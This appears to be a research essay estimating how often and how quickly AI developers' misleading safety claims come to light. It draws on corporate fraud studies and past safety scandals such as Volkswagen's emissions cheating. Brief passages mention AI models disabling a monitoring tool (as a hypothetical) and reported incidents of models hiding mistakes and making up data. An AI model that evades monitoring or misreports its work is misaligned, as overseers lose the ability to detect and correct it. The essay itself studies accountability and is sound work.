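# How likely AI companies' misrepresentations about safety are to be exposed, and how quickly

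## What counts as a misrepresentation, and how exposure is measured

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish a good deal about what a new model can do, how they tested it, which dangers they looked for and what they promise to do if they find one. Regulators, customers and investors rely on these statements about safety because the companies hold most of the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify". How far trust can go without verification depends partly on whether the public would find out if a company misled it about safety, and how soon.

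How quickly a misrepresentation is exposed may well depend on the kind of claim. AI researchers change jobs easily, many of them entered the field because the technology worried them, and reporters want the story, so a falsehood that dozens of them know about ought not to last long. But only a handful of people may know about a given test result or approval, and they have signed secrecy agreements and often own stock. Anthropic's public offering of November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so an employee with shares could lose a lot of money if the company's reputation suffered. Many safety claims are also so vague that no document could flatly contradict them.

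### Lies, half-truths, broken promises and mistakes

"Lying" is too narrow a word for the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. This excludes silence and true statements chosen to mislead, which philosophers call palters. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Similarly, a developer could truthfully announce that outside experts tested a model before release, and leave out that they tested an earlier version. Some philosophers would call that a lie too, but the label makes no difference to the person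 who relied on the announcement.

American securities law makes a more useful distinction between false statements, half-truths and pure omissions. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and its offering documents did not discuss a United Nations rule that capped the sulfur in ships' fuel. When the company later announced that customers were renting less storage, its stock fell 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against securities fraud. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers false statements and half-truths but not pure omissions, even where another regulation required the company to disclose the information. An omission is covered only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

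For AI companies too, a misrepresentation is a statement, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, that gives a materially false picture. The picture is materially false if the truth could have changed what a sensible regulator, customer or investor did. A company that publishes a list of its incidents but leaves out the worst one has misrepresented them, while a company that has never spoken about its incidents has not, though its silence may be open to other criticism.

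Selective reporting is harder to classify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to make their systems look good and may disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", the practice of looking safe by publishing measures that do little for safety. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the eight that went well as though they were the whole set is telling a half-truth, but mere emphasis doesn't count as one. Anthropic's filing for its stock offering led to a dispute over emphasis. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Two days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company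 mentions existential risk only briefly and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. Both objections could be right even if every sentence in the filing is true. A dispute over emphasis also has no date of exposure, since everyone could read the document from the first day.

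Promises need separate treatment because they are neither true nor false when made (unless the company never meant to keep them). A promise becomes a misrepresentation when the company breaks it but still implies that it complies. A company can also rewrite the promise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. He then checked whether a reader could learn from each developer's own account of a revision which commitments had changed and in which direction. A reader could not do so for 64% of the material changes, and for 30% the account did not identify even the general class of commitment. Three quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment, and developers left weakenings unannounced more often than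 strengthenings. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently. A quiet revision misleads people who trust the developer's summary, but it differs from a broken promise because anyone with both versions can compare them.

An honest error still counts as a misrepresentation because it gives the public a false picture. For example, a developer may run a poor test, believe the result and publish it. Intent is noted separately where it can be established, but usually it cannot be. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, observe that fraud in legal practice requires misrepresentation, materiality and intent. They could measure only the first two, because the lawsuits they studied settled before any verdict.

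The law on frontier AI is narrower. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the 2025 law SB 53, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from misstating how they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. One complaint in a LessWrong discussion, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that such a ban rewards companies for saying nothing about catastrophic risk. If companies respond that way, there will be fewer misrepresentations, but the public will know no more than before.

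### Four types of claim

Exposure depends most on who holds the evidence, and safety claims fall into four types on that basis. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of claim | Example | Who could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of released models | "The model refuses to help make nerve agents" | Anyone with access to the model |
| Published promises | "We test for dangerous abilities before every release" | Anyone who compares the promise with the public record, if the record goes that far |
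| Internal practice: testing, computing power given to safety, approvals | "The safety team approved the launch" | Staff, and outsiders whom the company lets in |
| Unreleased models and incidents | "No model has evaded our monitoring" | The few people who work with the model or dealt with the incident |

A claim about a released model often rests on a test that nobody outside the company can repeat. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, use the term "evidential inversion" for this pattern, in which the more depends on a safety claim, the less material the developer releases for checking it. They separate descriptive claims (the model achieved a certain score on a benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). Developers often publish the questions for an ordinary benchmark. When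 they state that expert testers found the model gave no worrying help with biological or nuclear weapons, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Outsiders can therefore catch a wrong score much more easily than an error in the conclusion that justified the release.

The gap is even wider for unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should tell others about the models they use for their own research and engineering. Outsiders would want to know how these models compare with the public ones, what tasks they do, how long they run without human direction, whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors, and who has access. The paper notes that Californian and European rules both touch on internal use, but neither specifies what a developer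 must disclose about it.

Companies make these claims in several places. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. California now requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. Safety frameworks contain the companies' promises, and a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Some developers also write risk reports, which assess the danger from their models as a whole. Anthropic has committed to publishing its own with few redactions and to giving outside reviewers private versions, as Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. Executives also make claims in interviews and in testimony to legislators.

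Incident reports are newer. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Securities filings are newer still for AI companies, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26. Leaving out a legally required fact is riskier in a registration statement than in a blog post, because a separate provision on registration statements creates liability for such omissions, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Macquarie case.

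Other statements never reach the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An official might find a falsehood in one of these summaries and deal with it privately.

### The two quantities, and when the clock starts

A misrepresentation is exposed when credible evidence against it becomes public. Rumors do not count until someone produces evidence. An official who discovers a falsehood and deals with it privately has detected it but not exposed it. A company that publicly corrects its own misrepresentation has also exposed it.

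The detection likelihood, written c, is the share of all misrepresentations, known and unknown, that ever come to light. The exposure lag is how long it takes for a misrepresentation to come to light, counting only those that do. A low c can go with short lags, because most misrepresentations might stay hidden while the rest come out within weeks.

The lag also depends on where one starts counting. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool on March 1, and engineers work out what happened on April 1. On June 1 the company publicly reports that its monitoring has worked without interruption, and on December 1 a newspaper prints the engineers' messages. The lag is nine months from the event, eight from when the company learned of it, and six from the misleading statement. The six-month figure is the exposure lag proper, because the company had made no false statement before June. When the company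 learned of the event matters most for blame. If the engineers had understood the event only in July, the June report would have been an honest error, at least until the company chose not to correct it.

Records seldom give all three dates. For example, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four items that California's incident notices must include: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The notices need not include the date the company learned of the incident. Statistics on fraud or industrial scandals may start from any of the three dates, so comparing two lags is of little use without knowing which date each starts from.

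### The hazard formula

A simple model joins the two quantities. Let d(t) be the chance that a misrepresentation has come out by time t. Then

d(t) = c(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something still hidden comes out, for those misrepresentations that will come out eventually. If λ is 0.5 a year, about 39% of those still hidden emerge in any given year. Their average lag is 1/λ, or two years, and half of them are out after about 17 months.

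Medical statisticians have long used the same construction, called a cure model, for groups of patients in which some will never relapse. *Simple Step-Stress Models with a Cure Fraction* (2018) traces it to work on breast cancer data and gives the general form. The share of the population that has not yet had the event equals the "cured" share plus the uncured share multiplied by the probability that an uncured member has not yet had the event. Substituting 1 − c for the cured share and e^(−λt) for that probability, then subtracting the result from one, gives the formula for d(t). In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026), "cured" can mean that the hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up, not necessarily that it is zero forever. "Never exposed" has the same sense here, because a misrepresentation may still come to light when an archive opens in sixty years,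 but that is too late to matter for decisions made today.

A constant λ is a simplification, because it implies that, among secrets that can come out at all, a three-year-old one is as likely to come out next month as a new one. The hazard probably jumps when a model goes on sale, when a team leaves together or when a court orders a company to hand over its files, and it falls as memories fade and people delete messages. Law can slow that fall by requiring companies to keep records. For example, a developer that redacts part of a document it publishes under the California statute must keep the full text for five years.

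A worse difficulty, especially for an industry this young, is that short records cannot distinguish a low c from a low λ. With c = 0.6 and λ = 0.5 a year, 13% of misrepresentations are exposed within six months. With c = 1 and λ = 0.28, the figure is also 13%. After ten years, 94% have been exposed in the second case, but only 60% in the first, where the rest never will be.

### What silence is worth

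Most safety claims stand unrefuted at any given moment. Whether this makes them more credible depends on whether we would have heard if they were false. *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg 2011) examines this kind of reasoning. In an Illinois Times essay, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades, on the grounds that he would have heard. It had fallen, but with little news coverage. By contrast, a sports fan who hears nothing about a star player being traded can reasonably conclude that the player is still on the team. On Goldberg's account, the inference is sound when some source would report the matter, covers such matters reliably, has had enough time and has stayed silent, and when the listener would have received its report. Sports desks meet these conditions, but it is unclear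 whether anyone meets them for the inside of an AI company. We use c to quantify the coverage and λ to quantify the time it needs.

Bayes' rule then gives the value of silence. Let π be the probability, before any time has passed, that a claim is a misrepresentation, and let d be the chance that a misrepresentation would have come out by now. For a claim that nobody has yet exposed,

posterior = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

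If 200 of 1,000 claims are misrepresentations, then π = 0.2. With a detection chance of d = 1/3, close to the best available estimate for fraud at large American corporations, about 67 of the 200 have been exposed. The remaining 133 are 14% of the 933 unexposed claims, only a little below the original 20%. With d = 0.9, only 20 misrepresentations remain among 820 unexposed claims, or 2.4%. In general, a lack of exposure multiplies the odds that a claim is a misrepresentation by 1 − d, so a detection chance of one third lowers the odds by one third.

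The length of the silence matters through d(t). With c = 0.6 and λ = 0.5 a year, six months of silence only lower the suspicion from 20% to about 18%. Two years lower it to 13% and five years to 10%. It never falls below 9%, because two in five misrepresentations never come out in this example. All these inputs are illustrative, and the values the evidence supports vary by type of claim.

The formula can understate the share of unexposed claims that are false, for two reasons. First, it assumes that critics never "expose" a true claim by mistake. If they sometimes do, a slightly larger share of the claims they leave alone is false. Second, it treats π and d as independent, and they probably are not. Dyck and colleagues cite research which found that firms start more frauds in booms, when monitoring is weaker and the gains from cheating are larger. A company that expects to get away with a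 misleading claim has more reason to make it, so π should be higher when d is low, which is also when a lack of exposure is the weakest evidence that a claim is true.

### Why exposed cases mislead

One can study only the misrepresentations that came out. This selection bias affects the count, the lags and the mix of cases.

Dyck and colleagues compare the count to an iceberg. Data on known frauds give the probability that a firm commits fraud and gets caught. To find how common fraud is, one has to divide that by the probability of getting caught given fraud:

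Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught, given fraud)

Six known cases imply ten in all if c, the share of cases exposed, is 0.6, and eighteen if it is one third. A short list of scandals could therefore come from either an honest industry or a secretive one. Telling which requires some way to estimate the total number of cases, such as a sudden burst of scrutiny that falls on only some firms.

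Measured lags are also biased, and the bias always makes exposure look faster than it is. Suppose that λ is again 0.5 a year, that several companies all made their misleading claims two years ago, and that a researcher now collects the cases that have surfaced. Every lag in the collection is shorter than two years, because claims with longer lags have not surfaced yet. The average lag in the collection is ten months, although the true average for claims that will eventually surface is two years. The calculation leaves out claims that will never surface.

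The public record will overrepresent misrepresentations that outsiders can test and underrepresent those that only a few people know about. If it shows many wrong claims about released models and few about internal approvals, companies may be more careful about approvals, or they may be equally careless about both and only the claims about released models were exposed.

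## How often corporate fraud is exposed, and after how long

In late 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of the large public companies in the United States, and these companies suddenly came under scrutiny. They all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for fraud that Andersen had missed. Journalists also searched these companies for frauds like Enron's, as did short sellers, who make money when a stock falls.

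Dyck and colleagues used this episode to estimate c, the share of frauds that come to light, at about one third for large American companies. No comparable experiment exists for claims about AI safety, so this figure is a natural starting point. However, company accounts have protections that most safety claims lack.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so its clients could not have cheated less in anticipation of it.

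The calculation rests on two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did, and after it, all of their fraud came out. If both hold, the rate of revealed fraud among Andersen's former clients equals the true rate of fraud. Among other companies, the revealed rate equals the true rate multiplied by the ordinary chance of exposure. Dividing one by the other leaves that chance:

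c = (share of other companies with a revealed fraud) / (share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud)

No single record of corporate fraud is complete, so they repeated the calculation with four. The broadest is securities class actions, in which shareholders sue together over misleading statements. The second is the subset of these that began with an auditor's resignation or warning. The third is restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, though they left out corrections of clerical errors. The fourth is the enforcement releases of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies in the United States. All four kinds of event are public, so the ratio estimates exposure and not just detection. The counts below follow from their published totals and ratios.

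| Type of revealed fraud | Former Andersen clients (of 353) | Other companies (of 2,404) | Estimated chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud revealed through an auditor | 7 | 14 | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 | 117 | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 | 48 | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 | 46 | 0.52 |

For example, the rate of fraud revealed through an auditor was 2.0% among Andersen's former clients and 0.6% among the other companies, or 0.29 times as high.

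Pooling all four measures gives 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.49. Dyck and colleagues prefer the estimate that pools only auditor-revealed fraud and restatements, which is 0.33 (0.24 to 0.45), because new auditors are good at finding false accounts but not much else. Class actions also cover cases like the auction house Sotheby's, which fixed prices with its rival Christie's and did not tell shareholders that its revenue depended on this. A new auditor could have checked every entry in the books without noticing the price-fixing. The SEC had little to gain from cases involving an auditor that no longer existed.

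Even 0.33 is probably too high, because the new auditors are unlikely to have found all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. About a quarter of these clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm, and these partners had reason to leave old mistakes alone. If the new auditors found only 80% of the fraud, the ordinary chance of exposure is 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The Enron scandal also made regulators and auditors more alert everywhere, so the "ordinary" companies in the comparison were under more scrutiny than usual, which also makes the estimate of c too high for normal times.

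### Checks on the one-third figure

Dyck and colleagues checked whether Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. If they were, more fraud would have come out among them at any level of scrutiny, and the estimate of c would be too low. The check compared the two groups in 1998 to 2000 on eight indicators, including statistical scores that flag suspicious accounts. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them, and looked cleaner on some scores. They restated their accounts somewhat more often (16.4% against 13.7% of other companies), but the gap could be due to chance. If it reflected a real difference in honesty, the estimate from restatements would rise only from 0.34 to about 0.40.

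The estimate from restatements also stays between 0.30 and 0.40 when one leaves out any single industry or region. The auditor measure is less stable because it rests on only 21 cases. It rises from 0.29 to 0.59 without communication and transport companies.

It is unclear whether the figure measures how much fraud comes out or only how fast. The counts cover 25 months, so the ratio is the chance that a fraud still hidden in November 2001 came out within about two years. The extra scrutiny may only have brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, the other companies should have caught up later, with more revelations than Andersen's former clients. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in 2004 to 2006, and conclude that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The test is not very strong, because for class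 actions and SEC releases it rests on about 50 cases each. That is too few to rule out that the other companies partly caught up, and the larger number of restatements slightly suggested that they did. The safest reading is that one third of hidden frauds come out within two years, and a somewhat higher share eventually.

### How common fraud is

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing this by the chance of exposure, 0.33, gives about 10% of large companies committing fraud in any year, whether or not it was exposed, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Using the ratio for class actions, 0.47, would give 7%.

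The same calculation for restatements gives 41%, with an interval of 30% to 55%. The count leaves out clerical errors, but Dyck and colleagues did not filter out misstatements that made no practical difference, so 41% is not an estimate of how many companies lied about something important.

Researchers using quite different methods arrived at 10% or more. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a statistical model of suspicious accounts that gives the same figure. Estimates of the chance of detection vary more. Zakolyukina (2018) modeled how chief executives weigh the gains and risks of manipulation, and concluded that 73% of them manipulate their accounts and that the chance of detection is only 6%. Part of the gap probably comes from what counts as manipulation, since small distortions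 are more common and harder to catch. Estimates for safety claims will also depend on how small a misstatement one counts.

Almost all of these data also predate the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audits and internal controls after Enron. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the law has made exposure more likely.

### How long frauds last

Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, studied how long companies keep publishing false accounts. They began with more than 900 SEC enforcement cases from 1982 to 2012. After they dropped banks, cases with unclear dates, cases without fraud charges and some others, 191 remained. They also left out frauds that began after 2006, so that every fraud had more than five years to surface. This reduces the bias toward frauds that surfaced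 quickly.

The average fraud in their sample affected 7.5 quarters of accounts, and the median affected six, or a year and a half. The longest lasted almost eight years. These durations run from the first false quarter to the last, so they differ somewhat from the time to exposure. A manager may stop cheating long before anyone finds out, or the SEC may take years to publish its case.

If the chance of getting caught were constant, an average duration of 7.5 quarters would imply a chance of about 13% per quarter, or a hazard rate λ of roughly 0.5 a year. In the data, the chance rises as a fraud goes on, perhaps because each new set of false accounts has to agree with all the previous ones.

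The paper also estimates what brings a fraud to an end. For a typical company in the sixth quarter of a fraud, the chance that the fraud stops that quarter is 11.7% in an ordinary quarter and 17.2% in the last quarter of the financial year, when an outside auditor has to examine the accounts. If the auditor also adds an explanatory note to the report, even one that looks harmless, the chance is 38.4%. In the year after a company announces a change of auditor, the quarterly chance is 18.8%, compared with 10.4% otherwise. Managers seem to know that the annual audit is a danger to them, as 57% of the frauds began in the first quarter of the financial year, which leaves the most time to prepare. Those frauds lasted over five quarters longer than the rest.

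Having a large auditing firm made no difference to how long a fraud lasted. Frauds lasted longer at big companies than at small ones, although more people watch big companies. Black and colleagues suggest that a large business has more places to hide things.

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) found longer durations in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, a study for COSO, which American accounting associations sponsor. They read every SEC enforcement release from 1998 to 2007 and identified 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraud. The average fraud lasted 31.4 months and the median 24, up from 23.7 and 21 in their earlier study of 1987 to 1997. Nearly all the companies had a clean audit opinion on their last set of false accounts. So although audits make a fraud more likely to end, the auditor's published opinion is weak evidence of whether one is going on.

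Both studies depend on which cases the SEC chose to pursue. The SEC has a limited budget and tends to bring cases it expects to win. Most of the accused companies neither admit nor deny the charge. The SEC is also slow. Although the releases Beasley and colleagues read run to the end of 2007, only 61 of the 347 companies had published false accounts for any period after 2002.

The most widely quoted figure on duration is much shorter, a median of 12 months from the start of a fraud to its detection. It comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases investigated by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. A third of the frauds lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. But 90% of the cases involved theft from an employer, such as fake invoices or padded expenses, and only 6% involved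 false financial statements. Frauds with false financial statements lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 23 months for those by owners and executives. The figures around two years are the relevant ones here, because senior people usually approve a company's public statements about safety.

In the survey, the median time to detection was 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group took part in the fraud. This is weaker evidence about colleagues who merely know of a fraud, because they have less to lose than participants if it is exposed. Detected frauds also may not become public. Investigators or employers informed the media in only 1% of cases, and 35% of the organizations that did not go to the police gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

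Data from China measure the exposure lag more directly. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) compares the date of each violation by a listed company with the date regulators announced it. Half of the violations on the main board went undetected for at least two years, and half of those on the boards for smaller companies for at least one year. Some took more than ten years to detect. Of the frauds that regulators eventually found, only 2.2% were still undetected after eight years. The paper therefore treats a company with eight clean years as honest, but if most fraud never comes out, many such companies are guilty. Olympus, a Japanese company that Dyck and colleagues mention, hid a $730 million loss for two decades.

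The duration studies also help estimate how much fraud eventually comes out. If λ is about 0.5 a year, about two thirds of the frauds that will ever come out do so within 25 months. If a third of all hidden frauds surface in that time, the eventual share is one third divided by two thirds, or about half. This calculation is rough because it combines two samples and treats the end of a fraud as its exposure. The one-third figure is also biased upward, which biases the result upward. Still, the calculation suggests that between a third and a half of frauds at large companies eventually come out, typically after one and a half to two and a half years.

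### Why undetected fraud grows

A fraud may grow while it goes unnoticed. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) examined 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate manipulation. The largest fifth made up 92% of the total amount misstated, measured relative to the size of each company. The paper explains this concentration with a model in which a manager does not know whether the company's monitor is effective. An effective monitor sometimes catches fraud and punishes large frauds more than proportionally, while an ineffective one never catches any. The manager starts with a small fraud. If it isn't caught, the monitor is more likely to be ineffective, so the next fraud can be larger.

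The manager can use Bayes' rule just as the public can use it to judge how much it means that no fraud has been exposed. Suppose the manager initially thinks the monitor is equally likely to be effective or ineffective, and an effective monitor would catch 30% of frauds each year. After four years of fraud without being caught, the manager should think there is a 19% chance that the monitor is effective. If an effective monitor would catch 60% a year, that chance falls to 2.5%. More intensive monitoring catches more managers, but those who aren't caught can be almost certain that the monitor is ineffective. Cheynel and colleagues prove that stricter monitoring can even increase fraud for this reason. They also show that it can help to leave very small frauds unpunished and punish large ones severely, because managers then learn less from getting away with a minor fraud.

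Some monitors are ineffective. Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC received six substantive complaints about the fraudster Bernard Madoff and did not act on them. A developer that leaves a bad test result out of a system card could learn in the same way how closely anyone reads it. If the model applies to AI developers too, the misrepresentations that eventually come out will often be large ones that began as small omissions.

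### From accounts to safety claims

Public companies must follow detailed accounting standards and pay an outside auditor every year. Financial analysts and short sellers study their figures, and lawyers can earn large fees by suing them. Even so, about two thirds of frauds apparently stay hidden for at least two years. Most AI safety claims have been subject to few of these checks, and the fraud studies give some idea of how much each check helps to expose fraud.

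The annual audit makes only a modest difference. If every quarter carried the ordinary 11.7% chance of ending a fraud, about 39% of frauds would end within a year. With one quarter at the audit rate of 17.2%, the figure is 43%, and with an explanatory note from the auditor it is 58%. This comparison understates the value of auditing as a whole, because all the companies in the sample had auditors and a manager who expects an audit must be careful all year. Analysts make a larger difference. A fraud in its sixth quarter has a 6.6% chance of ending that quarter if no analyst follows the company, and a 12.3% chance if at least one does. At those rates, 24% and 41% of frauds would end within a year. Further analysts add nothing measurable, so the benefit seems to come from having anyone independent study the figures at all. When new analysts start to follow a company, its fraud tends to last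 longer, perhaps because outsiders take their interest as a sign of quality.

Dyck and colleagues repeated the Andersen comparison for companies with assets below $750 million. For restatements, the estimated chance of exposure was 0.42, not far from the 0.34 for large companies. For securities fraud, it was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for large companies, probably because small companies cannot pay enough to attract class-action lawyers, so fewer people look for misleading statements. A private AI company is in a similar position, however much it is worth, because it has no public shareholders who could bring such a suit.

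The lack of standards is a greater handicap, though harder to quantify. A restatement is possible only because accounting rules define what counts as revenue, so two accountants with the same records will usually agree on whether a figure is wrong. No comparable rule defines how hard a developer must try to draw out a dangerous ability before saying that a model lacks it, so even a critic with all the internal documents might be unable to prove such a claim false.

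Accounting frauds also have to continue. A company that has invented revenue must invent more the next quarter or explain the drop, which may be why the chance of getting caught rises with time. A company that falsely says its staff tested a model thoroughly before release doesn't have to repeat the claim, and few people have any reason to return to it after the next model comes out. The hazard rate for one-off claims like this probably falls with time, so those that aren't exposed soon may never be.

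Many safety misrepresentations would resemble the Sotheby's case more than an inflated sales figure, because the company would be staying silent about something that happened inside it. In an earlier set of class actions that Dyck and colleagues collected, 35% of cases involved failing to disclose an underlying violation of the law. Their experiment is weakest for this type of fraud because new auditors could not easily find it. The one-third figure therefore comes from the kinds of fraud that outsiders with access to the books are best at catching.

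New kinds of misconduct may be even less likely to be exposed. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some companies secretly backdated executives' stock options to days when the share price had been low. Hardly anyone knew to look for this until a researcher described the pattern in 2005. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that 12% of public companies had chief executives or directors whose options were dated suspiciously often on the day of the month with the lowest share price. Black and colleagues report that after the practice became known, the SEC uncovered several long-running cases. Outsiders are still learning what can go wrong in tests of AI models and in companies' internal use of them, so some misleading claims may go undetected for now because nobody has thought to ask the right question.

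Exposure may also be more likely at AI companies because reporters, researchers and regulators can concentrate on a handful of frontier developers rather than thousands of corporations. The developers are therefore always under the kind of scrutiny that Andersen's former clients faced, but those clients were exposed largely because new auditors could inspect their books. Outsiders can test released models themselves, so the one-third figure is probably too low for claims about those models. For claims about internal testing, approvals and incidents, scrutiny helps only if an insider talks or the company lets outsiders in. Without either, one third within two years looks more like an upper limit than a middle estimate.

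The stock market could make up part of the difference. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November 2026, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been public for two decades. Short sellers can bet against both companies, and investors can sue if a misleading safety claim costs them money. According to Dyck and colleagues, however, lawyers usually search a company's past reports for misrepresentations only after its stock has fallen sharply. They have no reason to start looking for a false claim about safety testing that has never affected the price.

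## How long safety deceptions lasted in other industries

Fraud statistics mostly concern false financial accounts. An AI developer that misdescribes its tests is more like a company that misleads people about the safety or performance of its product. The table shows how long six well-known cases of this kind took to come out, which ranged from three weeks to almost twenty years.

| Company | What it claimed or left out | Who inside knew | What broke it open | Start and exposure | Lag |
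|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Did not report that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian | More than 100 employees | A state regulator, after federal officials received the video | October 2023 to October 2023 | 3 weeks |
| Boeing | Let a regulator believe that flight software worked only in a rare maneuver | Two technical pilots | A crash that killed 189 people | November 2016 to November 2018 | 2 years |
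| Theranos | Said it could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger | Executives and laboratory staff | A newspaper investigation | September 2013 to October 2015 | 2 years |
| Volkswagen | Certified and advertised its diesel cars as clean | At least six supervisors, and engineers under them | A university's road test | November 2007 to September 2015 | Almost 8 years |
| General Motors (GM) | Said a faulty ignition switch was not a safety issue | Engineers, and by 2012 lawyers and safety managers | An expert working for a plaintiff | June 2005 to February 2014 | Almost 9 years |
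| DuPont | Did not report that the chemical PFOA had reached fetuses and drinking water | Company scientists and others who handled their results | A court order in a farmer's lawsuit | June 1981 to March 2001 | Almost 20 years |

Of these cases, Volkswagen's claims were the easiest for outsiders to check and DuPont's were the hardest. Anyone with the right equipment could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust emissions, but the evidence against DuPont was in the company's own files.

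### Volkswagen's road test

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. The company later admitted, in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, that supervisors had realized the engine could not meet the limits and still attract buyers. Engineers therefore wrote a "defeat device", the term in American law for software that cheats an emissions test. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. When the software recognized the sequence, it kept emissions within the limit. On the road it switched to another mode, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the law allowed.

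Some employees objected. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that the software, which came from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, was purely a way to cheat the test. That fall, lower-level engineers took their concerns to a head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers investigating broken parts used a document to explain the software to two more supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document. The engineers then improved the software so that it also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, since the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told customers that the update was an improvement.

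Nobody at the company told American regulators about the software until August 2015, more than nine years after the first warning. The people who knew included at least six supervisors, the engineers under them and staff at an outside engineering firm. A secret can therefore last for years even when many people know it and some of them disapprove.

The first serious evidence came in March 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured while driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, had commissioned the study. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

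The road test showed that the emissions were high but not why, which let Volkswagen offer false explanations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how employees spent the next year and a half giving regulators data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The regulators ran their own tests, asked increasingly specific questions, and finally threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee told California's air regulator, against supervisors' instructions, that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the violation on September 18.

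The lag of almost eight years in the table runs from November 2007, when a supervisor promoted the cars in California as "green diesel", to the EPA's announcement. If the road test counts as exposure, the lag is about six years and four months. Volkswagen's secret lasted mainly because nobody had done a fairly simple test.

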